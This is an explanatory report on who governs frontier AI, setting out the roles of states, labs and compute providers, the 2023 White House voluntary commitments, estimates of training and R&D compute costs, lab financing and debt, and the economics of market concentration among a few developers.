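# Who governs frontier AI when few can afford to build it: the division of roles between states, labs and compute providers

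## Which governance roles are in question, and who could fill them?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Only a few companies, known as labs, develop them, because the work costs so much. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, do it almost entirely on rented machines. Governments want a say over the models to protect public safety and national security, though they mostly don't build the models or own the hardware.

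Governing frontier AI involves several separate jobs, including writing the rules, testing the models and deciding whether to release them to the public. States, labs and compute providers (the companies that own AI data centres and rent out their capacity) each have some claim to some of these jobs, based on their position in the process of making a model.

### How a model is made and run

A frontier model is a neural network: many layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. They fit in computer files, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run them. Microsoft warned in a May 2023 policy paper that "it is currently trivial to move model weights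 across borders".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. Pre-training then gives the model its broad knowledge, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model with selected examples and with feedback that rewards good answers. It needs less compute (processing power) but much more human labour, and developers alternate it with tests until the model does what they want. Finally, they add filters, tools and an interface to make a product, such as ChatGPT, which is the system around the GPT-5 model.

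Inference means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Each answer takes far less compute than training, but the total adds up, and newer systems that reason step by step before replying use more. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. A lab that rents compute therefore still depends on its provider after training ends, for as long as it sells the product.

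Two deployment choices matter a good deal for governance. A lab can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it, and a rule that applies only at public release does not cover that use. A lab can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can recall such a model, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring. Most of the best-known models are closed, so users send requests to the company's servers and never receive the weights.

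### From chip factory to user

The supply chain starts with chip design. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index; Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the designers' leading chips. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory these chips need. TSMC then joins memory and processor in one package. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, a shortage of any of these parts can limit how fast frontier compute grows and who gets it.

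Most finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the compute it covers at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The labs come next in the chain, and Epoch AI measures their use in H100-equivalents, each equal to the compute of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its central estimates for December 2025 range from about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.6 million for Google DeepMind to 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, with Anthropic and Meta in between, though the margins of error are wide. Together, the five use roughly a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide.

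GPT-4 shows how the links connect. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco developed it on a supercomputer near Des Moines, Iowa, which Microsoft had built for their exclusive use with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The model then ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Some people used it through OpenAI's ChatGPT, and others through applications that businesses had built on a service Microsoft sold them. A government that wanted to influence GPT-4 in 2023 could therefore have approached the chip supplier, the owner of the Iowa data centre, the developer, or the businesses using the model in their applications.

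The categories overlap, which complicates any plan to have one kind of company watch another. Google designs chips, owns data centres, runs a lab and rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. SpaceX, which also owns a lab, has begun renting capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

### The roles, and three ways of holding one

The table lists seven governance roles and what each kind of actor could do in them, including some possibilities that no one has taken up.

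| Role | State | Lab | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Setting rules**: deciding what developers and users must or must not do | Pass laws, issue regulations, require licences | Write its own safety policy and terms of use | Put conditions in rental contracts |
| **Testing**: finding out what a model can do and how it fails | Run a testing body, or require outside tests | Test during development; invite outsiders in | Check who a customer is and how much compute a job uses |
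| **Deciding on release**: whether and when a model leaves the lab | Require approval, or forbid release | Release, delay or withhold; publish the weights or keep them | Refuse to host the model |
| **Deciding on access**: who may use the model or the hardware | Restrict exports of chips, services or weights | Admit, limit or exclude users | Choose which labs and customers get capacity |
| **Enforcing**: acting against those who break the rules | Fine, sue, prosecute | Suspend users' accounts | Cut off compute |
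| **Funding**: paying for development | Give grants, buy services | Spend revenue and investors' money | Invest in labs, or supply compute on favourable terms |
| **Owning**: holding the model, the hardware or the company | Buy a stake, or build a public lab or data centre | Own the weights | Own the chips, and sometimes the lab |

The least familiar entries, those for compute providers, draw on *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which argues that these companies could secure models against theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do comparable work for governments when they check identities and turn people away. The testing entry is deliberately modest because a provider would need to see a customer's code and data to know which data went into a model or whether the lab ran a particular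 safety test. From billing and basic technical data alone, it can count the compute and probably tell a large training run from inference.

Knowing who could fill a role leaves open what entitles them to it, and there are three quite different answers.

An actor holds a role *by law* when a statute, regulation or executive order grants the power and the state can compel others to comply. The US government controls exports of advanced AI chips by law, so a seller needs a licence whether or not it agrees with the policy.

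A role held *by contract* binds only the parties and lasts only as long as the terms do. The parties can change who does what, and who profits, by agreeing to new terms. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from the products that Microsoft hosted, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

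The remaining source is mere possession of the technology. A lab decides when to release a model because only it controls the machines that store the weights. No one appointed it to decide, and possession doesn't oblige it to consult anyone or give reasons. The lab can also lose exclusive control quickly, either because a thief copies the weights or because it publishes them and gives up its say over who uses them.

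A single role can depend on law, contract and practical control at once. For access to a closed model, the state may have the legal power to forbid foreign customers, the cloud company a contractual right to serve its own customers, and the lab the practical ability to cut off anyone's access. When they disagree, a court can order the lab to act, but only the lab, or whoever hosts the model, can carry out the order.

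### The starting position in mid-2023

In the summer of 2023, the companies that owned the technology held most of the governance roles in the United States. The labs decided what to build, how to test it and when to release it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, described the leading developers' safety standards as "self-imposed" and said that society should not rely on self-restraint alone. It proposed that a new regulator license both the most capable models and the data centres they run on. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked Congress for a licensing regime the week before, but Congress did not create one that year.

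Compute providers asked their customers few questions. They had legal duties concerning personal data and child abuse material, but Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, found that US cloud companies had no obligation to verify who a customer was before providing advanced AI compute. Export controls had restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, yet a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet. An executive order of January 2021 had told the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but three years later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was still only a proposed rule, so providers were not yet required to make those checks.

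For the models themselves, the US government relied on promises. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments, which the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out in full. The companies would:

- test models internally and with outside experts for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
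- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- carry out research on risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Where the original commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, which left out GPT-4 and any later model that only matched it. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the test to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The new wording works better for a company behind the leaders, because it covers each model that surpasses the company's previous best. It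 still exempts a powerful model that is weaker than the same company's best.

Set against the table, the commitments mostly cover testing and sharing the results, and barely address release. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text does not explain how a company should decide whether to publish its model's weights, or what it must do after a bad test result. A lab could find a dangerous ability, report it and still release the model without violating the commitments as written. The agreement also contained no penalties, and PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that it did not settle who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

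*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored how well the 16 eventual signatories kept the eight commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

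That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers counted only what companies had published, and companies have good reason to keep their defences private. Some signatories also develop few models and so have few weights to guard. The study does show that outsiders cannot tell whether most of the companies kept this promise, because the White House set up no way to check.

Its officials described the arrangement as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, with the companies intending to keep their promises until regulation replaces them. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the same view in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three months later, Executive Order 14110 added some legally binding reporting duties. A later administration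 rescinded the order, but nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments.

### Authority in one place, decisions in another

Chesterman (2026), a scholar of international law, argues in the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that weak promises reflect a deeper problem than the newness of the industry. States can still close a market, block chip exports and impose costs on any company within reach, but private firms decide what to build, how fast, with which safeguards and when to release it. When the members of the United Nations adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to keeping their own digital laws in line with international law, but only asked technology companies to respect human rights.

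The firms also hold most of the information a state would need to use its powers well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published early that year, found that risk management was still largely voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. It also found that policymakers knew little about how companies develop, safeguard and test most advanced models, and least about those used only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also means officials often have to rely on what the labs report about themselves. Heim and colleagues doubt that such reports will stay reliable as the incentives to slant them grow.

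## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

The labs control frontier models because they can pay to make them. The final training run for one of the largest models now costs around a billion dollars or more. Reports of a model's cost often include only this run, which produces the released model, but the leading labs each spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. Companies rarely publish either figure, so researchers estimate both from hardware, prices and, since early 2026, the documents that AI companies file before selling shares to the public.

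### Pricing a single run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method for estimating training costs. It covers 41 models published between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each in the top ten for training compute when it was released.

Their preferred estimate starts from the fact that a lab still has its chips when a run ends. By then better chips have come on the market and the old ones are worth less, so the researchers charge the run only for the value lost while it lasted. Accountants call this amortisation. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after a year on their assumptions, which follow the historical pace of improvement in computing power per dollar. The hardware cost of a run is then roughly:

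> value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate at which a chip is losing value when the run begins. A 90-day run therefore uses up about 8% of the hardware's starting value. The estimate also includes the cost of electricity, calculated from the chips' power draw, the data centre's cooling overhead and the local price.

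For GPT-4 this gives $40 million, the highest figure in the sample. That is the relevant cost for a company that keeps its chips busy for years. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million, which is the capital somebody had to find before training could begin.

A simpler approach multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Its estimates are about twice as high on average. They are probably too high, because most labs own their hardware or have private deals below the list price.

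Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, and energy only 2–6%. The staff figures are rough because the researchers had to guess how much time each person named on a paper had spent on the model, allowing for anything from 5% to 80% of a full-time job.

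The amortised cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4 times a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices give 2.5 times a year. The two methods produce cost estimates that differ by a factor of two but nearly identical growth rates, so the growth rate is the more reliable result. Cottier and colleagues extend it from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to forecast a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027.

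### Why newer estimates show faster growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training costs are growing 3.5 times a year. It doesn't show how it derives this figure, but two others on the same page give a similar result. Training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year.

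Most of the gap between 2.4 and 3.5 therefore seems to come from what each figure covers. The older estimate goes back to 2016 and includes systems that play games or generate images, whereas Epoch AI's compute trend covers only leading language models, during the years of heaviest investment. The older estimate also includes Google's own chips, called TPUs, whose production cost Cottier and colleagues had to estimate. Excluding them raises the growth rate from 2.4 to 3.0.

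The assumed growth rate makes a large difference over a few years. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the cost would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027 if it grew 2.4 times a year, and about $4.7 billion if it grew 3.5 times a year.

Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company that is now SpaceXAI, offers a rough check on these projections. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform just under 10^15 of these a second, but in practice a training run gets perhaps a quarter of that. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would have cost about $1.1 billion. The amortised method gives roughly half that, which for mid-2025 lies between the two growth paths. The forecast of a billion-dollar run by 2027 therefore looks sound, though the first such run may come earlier.

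### The final run is a small part of the bill

Before a final training run, a lab tests ideas at smaller scales, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, measured how much of the research and development (R&D) budget this work takes. They used the compute spending that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

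| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu calculated the last column for the Chinese companies by estimating the FLOP that went into each released model and converting them into chip-hours and then dollars, as in the Grok 4 example. They matched each year's spending to models released one quarter later, since labs pay for a model months before its release. Outsiders don't know how efficiently the chips ran or what the companies paid, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values.

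The margins of error are wide. A single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and leaving out the whole Hailuo family cuts the company's share to about 12%. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only rented compute, so its true share may be lower than the table shows. The final run would probably make up a larger share of total operations than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

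Even so, all three companies spent most of their research compute on something other than the models they released. The finding also corrects older work by Cottier and colleagues, which assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run. The new shares imply that R&D as a whole costs more than 4 times as much as the final runs at MiniMax, 8 times at Z.ai and 10 times at OpenAI, although these totals include basic research that also serves future models.

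A rule that regulates AI by the size of training runs, but counts only the final run, would cover about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. A later developer that already knows which ideas work can skip some of the experiments and so match an older model for less money.

### A worked example: 90 days on a one-gigawatt site

The largest AI data centres now draw about a gigawatt or more, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one at $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the buildings and equipment last five years, they cost $7.6 billion a year, and operating costs bring the total to $8.5 billion. A training run that occupied the whole site for 90 days would cost 90/365 of that, or about $2.1 billion.

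Epoch AI gets the same annual cost, $8.5 billion, with a more careful method that includes interest and assumes buildings last longer than servers. The result depends heavily on how soon the computing equipment becomes obsolete. If it lasts three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion and the cost of the 90-day run to $3.2 billion. If it lasts seven years, they fall to $7 billion and $1.7 billion.

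Estimates of the building cost also vary. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has spoken of up to $50 billion per gigawatt, which would make the run cost about $2.7 billion. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the 1.1-gigawatt site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt. Part of the gap between that figure and the $38 billion model probably arises because the model counts only the power that reaches the computing equipment, not the power used for cooling.

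The $2.1 billion excludes researchers' pay, data and earlier experiments. It is also based on cost price, whereas a lab that rents must cover the owner's profit. Years before the run starts, somebody must also commit the full $38 billion, which is about 18 times the cost of the run, compared with 20 times for GPT-4.

### What the labs spend and owe

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that running the entire company, including staff, cost about $9.7 billion in 2025.

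Research still takes most of the compute. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and, by its own estimate, used less than a third of it to serve customers.

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. OpenAI's earlier spending looks smaller than it would under Anthropic's accounting rules. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic counts all the revenue and pays for the compute. Epoch AI notes that until 2026 OpenAI counted only its 20% share of the revenue from its partner's sales of OpenAI models and left the compute bill to the partner.

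Future obligations are far larger than current spending. In a November filing, Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). This is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. The total includes $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. It excludes a further $150–175 billion of expected compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

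Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments are promises to buy capacity as suppliers deliver it, under contracts that run for up to 20 years, not loans it must pay back. It has a strong reason to sign multi-year contracts, because short-term deals cost "significantly more". Short-term deals supplied $5.0 billion of its compute in the third quarter, about half the total, and the company named this as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss.

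### Where the money comes from

Customers now supply a large part of the money for developing frontier models. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion would have covered its compute bill and left about $7 billion for salaries and all other costs.

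Investors supply much of the rest by buying shares. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It went public in November in an offering of about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

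Some suppliers have invested through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through such notes between 2023 and 2025. The notes explain Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in one quarter. When the company's value rises, the shares it owes the noteholders become worth more, and accounting rules require it to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

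The newest method lets a lab use equipment that others borrowed money to buy. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of such debt for Anthropic. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion in stages to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Anthropic leases them for five years, and its rent repays the lenders, who can claim the machines if Anthropic stops paying.

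Broadcom, a supplier that profits from sales of the systems, has promised to cover most of any shortfall on $30 billion of this debt. Most of the lenders it protects accept 5.75% interest, while those who lent the unprotected $4.5 billion get 8.5%. Broadcom's promise is worth slightly less than this gap suggests, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. A similar arrangement, in which Google covers part of the risk, raised another $15.2 billion to build five data centres.

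Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company warned investors that these three could put their own needs first when compute is scarce. Anthropic has begun leasing data centres itself, partly to depend less on the three companies.

Epoch AI projected in June that the five hyperscalers' capital spending would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. A company in that position has to use up its reserves, borrow or sell shares. The hyperscalers' capital spending reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported an expected total of nearly $700 billion for the year. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and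 Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

### Will finance limit growth?

Epoch AI concludes from the Anthropic deals that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The timing supports this, since Anthropic announced its $50 billion building plan when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders agreed to much of the debt before that revenue rose sharply.

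The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become "the primary bottleneck", in an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which are compute providers much smaller than the hyperscalers. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a lab with fast-growing revenue and a guarantee from Broadcom can borrow on terms that a smaller company may not get. The executives also have an interest in the subject, since their companies need to raise money to build.

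The Anthropic case is limited evidence, though. Most of the debt depends on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, which also sell the equipment. If demand for AI fell, they would have to honour those guarantees just as their own sales were dropping, and lenders would presumably be more cautious about the next deal. Cottier and colleagues had already named investment as a possible bottleneck in 2024, arguing that developers would struggle to raise enough capital unless investors expected the returns to justify it.

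Arithmetic also suggests that the present pace can't last long. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling every year. Two more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to $640 billion, close to what all the hyperscalers combined expected to invest in 2026. Revenue would have to keep up, and for now it does. It grew 47% in the third quarter, which would be more than fourfold growth if sustained for a year, but it had grown 144% the quarter before. If revenue growth slows much further while growth in compute spending doesn't, Anthropic will need more from investors and suppliers each year to meet commitments it has already signed.

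## Why does the cost leave so few developers, and could that change?

A lab spends most of the money for a model before anyone uses it. Economists call this a fixed cost because it doesn't change with the number of customers. Serving each additional customer adds only a very small variable cost. Industries with this pattern tend to have few firms because the firm with the most customers has the lowest cost per customer and can charge less than the others.

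Suppose, for illustration, that a lab spends $20 billion a year on developing models and $30 a year on serving each user. With 10 million users, it needs $2,030 a year from each to cover its costs. With 100 million it needs $230, and with a billion only $50. A lab with 100 million users therefore has to charge more than four times as much as one with a billion, for a model that is no better.

### One model, many markets

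*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a draft for the journal *Economic Policy*, applies this to AI. It adds a cost between training and serving, that of adapting a model to a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. Adapting a model costs much less than training one, and the customer often supplies the data.

The same model can edit text, check code and plan a holiday, so a lab that enters a new line of business spreads the same training cost over more sales. Economists call this an economy of scope, meaning that one firm can make several products for less than separate firms could. A newcomer that wants to serve only hospitals would have to pay for a whole frontier model, so in practice it adapts someone else's.

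Korinek and Vipra forecast that the market for the most capable models would concentrate, and that competition would be intense among models behind the frontier, which cost far less to build. The market of early 2024 fitted this well. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored about 90% on a standard knowledge test, their nearest rival scored 81%, and models from companies in the United States, France and China were clustered behind.

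Competitors closed the gap with OpenAI within months. The revised version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. When users compared answers, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat fifth-placed Meta's only 57% of the time. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, had reached third place 17 months after its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone "willing to spend the requisite sum" could enter the market.

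The competition was so fierce that, according to many observers, prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. A lab in that position depends on investors to fund its next training run. Korinek and Vipra compared this to the early years of online platforms, when many firms accepted losses in the hope of being among the few survivors. They therefore thought the market could still become concentrated despite the rivalry of 2024, though they did not claim to know whether it would.

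### How many labs can break even?

A simple division gives an upper limit on the number of labs a market can support:

> number of labs = customers' total payments above serving costs ÷ yearly cost of staying at the frontier

Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay labs a total of $100 billion a year above serving costs, and staying at the frontier costs each lab $20 billion a year. At most five labs could break even. If the cost grew 3.5-fold the next year, to $70 billion, while the total margin doubled to $200 billion, at most two could break even, because three would average only $67 billion each. After another year at the same rates, the margin would be $400 billion and the cost $245 billion, leaving room for only one lab.

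The market in this example quadruples in two years, yet four of its five labs still drop out. The number that can stay depends on how fast the cost grows relative to the margin. If the margin had also grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, all five could have stayed, and if the cost had grown by a factor of only 2.4 in the first year, four could have. Korinek and Vipra likewise argue, without numbers, that rising investment needs push the market towards a natural monopoly while rising demand pushes the other way, and that nobody knows which will rise faster.

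Five is also a high estimate because it assumes the labs share the margin equally. If the leader takes half, the other four have $50 billion between them, enough for only two to cover a $20 billion cost. Competition among more labs also pushes prices down, which shrinks the total margin.

However, some companies can keep developing frontier models without breaking even on AI. Google and Meta have profits from advertising, and investors have funded years of losses. Meta gave its Llama models away, since it earned its money elsewhere. The formula is therefore better at predicting which companies can keep developing these models for a decade than which are doing so in a given year.

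Demand has grown fast in 2026. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold in about eight months, faster than most estimates of cost growth. The example implies that this should have made room for more labs, but it assumes that outside forces set the cost of staying at the frontier, when the labs themselves decide how much to spend.

### Why a bigger market may not hold more labs

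The economist John Sutton addressed this problem in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is money a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. Sutton called sunk costs exogenous in industries where technology largely fixes them, as with the price of a factory of efficient size. In these industries, more firms can afford a factory as demand grows, and concentration can fall towards zero.

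In other industries, firms choose how large their sunk costs are, because they can win customers by spending more on advertising or research. Sutton called such costs endogenous. As the market grows, a given share of it becomes worth more, so each firm spends more and competing becomes more expensive. Sutton compared food and drink industries in six countries. Salt and sugar, which firms barely advertise, could have many producers where the market was large, but heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereal and soft drinks stayed concentrated even in the biggest countries.

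A similar, simplified model shows why the number of labs can be independent of market size. Suppose labs divide a $100 billion margin according to what they spend, and a lab that spends twice as much as a rival earns 2.8 (2^1.5) times as much. Each lab raises its spending until another dollar brings in less than a dollar. With three labs, each stops at a third of the margin, about $33 billion, and just breaks even. If a fourth entered, all four would lose money. If the margin doubles, each lab doubles its spending to $67 billion, and the market still supports only three labs.

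If *r* is the power, the maximum number of labs is *r* ÷ (*r* − 1). This limit depends on how strongly customers reward the better-funded lab, not on the size of the market. If *r* fell to 1.2, up to six labs could survive, and if it fell to 1 or below, there would be no limit.

Frontier AI looks like a case of endogenous sunk costs. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and a model's performance, so a lab can be fairly confident that more spending will produce a better model. Anthropic's spending on compute has also roughly kept pace with its revenue, much as Sutton's theory predicts.

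But spending more secures a lead less reliably than the theory requires. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took over seven times as much training compute as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later. On Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, Grok 4 got 147 and GPT-5 got 150. Both compute figures are speculative and the scores' margins of error overlap, but the extra compute did not produce a better model.

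Sutton's later book, *Technology and Market Structure* (1998), adds that more firms can survive by specialising when research for one group of customers does little for another. General-purpose models make specialising harder, because one research programme improves the product for everybody. But if many customers come to prefer a cheap model, or one they can run on their own machines, a developer will no longer win the whole market by outspending everyone on capability.

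Network effects and user data do less to concentrate the AI market than they did for online platforms. Korinek and Vipra point out that a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join, unlike a member of a social network. User data helps improve a model, but it isn't the main source of progress. Habit probably matters more, because people who are used to one assistant need to see a clear benefit before they switch.

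### When the landlord owns shares

Vertical integration means that one company works at several stages of a supply chain. Google is the clearest case, with its own chips, data centres, lab and search engine. Integration can lower prices, because when separate firms make the chips, rent them out and build the model, each adds a profit margin that the customer pays. An integrated company also needn't fear that a supplier will raise its price once the lab has built everything around that supplier's hardware.

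Such a company can harm rivals by refusing them compute, charging them more, or keeping them off the office software and phones through which they reach customers. Korinek and Vipra worried in particular about Microsoft, which was developing models that competed with OpenAI's and could have used its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider to "strangle" it. That worry has eased since Microsoft gave up exclusivity in January 2025 and its right to match other providers' offers that October, though it kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

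A cloud company with a stake like this in a lab also profits from renting it compute, so it may keep the lab going when an ordinary investor would give up. This can raise the number of labs, but it can also mean that several apparent competitors answer to the same few backers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have a stake in Anthropic, for example.

Weaker labs have sometimes disappeared without a formal takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection, one of the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon did a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suggest that these start-ups had realised how fast the required investment was growing.

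Competition authorities have examined such partnerships closely but changed little. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and about Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. Its staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had gained shares of revenue, certain rights to be consulted and access to sensitive technical information. The labs had promised to spend much of the investment on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that these arrangements could make it harder for labs to switch provider and for other developers to get compute and engineers, but did not find that anyone had broken the law.

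Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined five deals under merger law. It decided it had no jurisdiction over Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, or over Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral. It had jurisdiction over Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff, but approved the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, so there was no merger to review.

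These decisions were mostly about whether merger law applied. That law requires a change of control, but a minority stake combined with a long cloud contract can give a company a great deal of leverage without one. The British authority never ruled on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was good for competition.

Most of the other remedies that Korinek and Vipra discuss, such as shared data and common technical standards, would make it easier to enter the market or change supplier, but would not reduce the cost of compute. Publishing research results would reduce it, since labs spend most of their research compute on experiments rather than final runs. But publishing could also spread dangerous knowledge, and Korinek and Vipra accept that safety may at some point have to come before competition.

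### Can cleverness replace compute?

A Google memo that leaked in 2023 argued that the leading labs had "no moat", meaning that nothing stopped others from overtaking them. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, connect this to the labs' constant race to release slightly better models. If the memo was right, the reasoning about fixed costs matters much less, because a rival with better ideas could do the same work at a fraction of the cost.

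DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, seemed to prove the point in January 2025, when its R1 model nearly matched OpenAI's o1, which had introduced step-by-step reasoning a few months before. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 ten times as much, though the o1 figure is a very rough guess. At the efficiency and rental price used earlier for Grok 4, training would have cost about $9 million for R1 and $90 million for o1, not counting earlier experiments.

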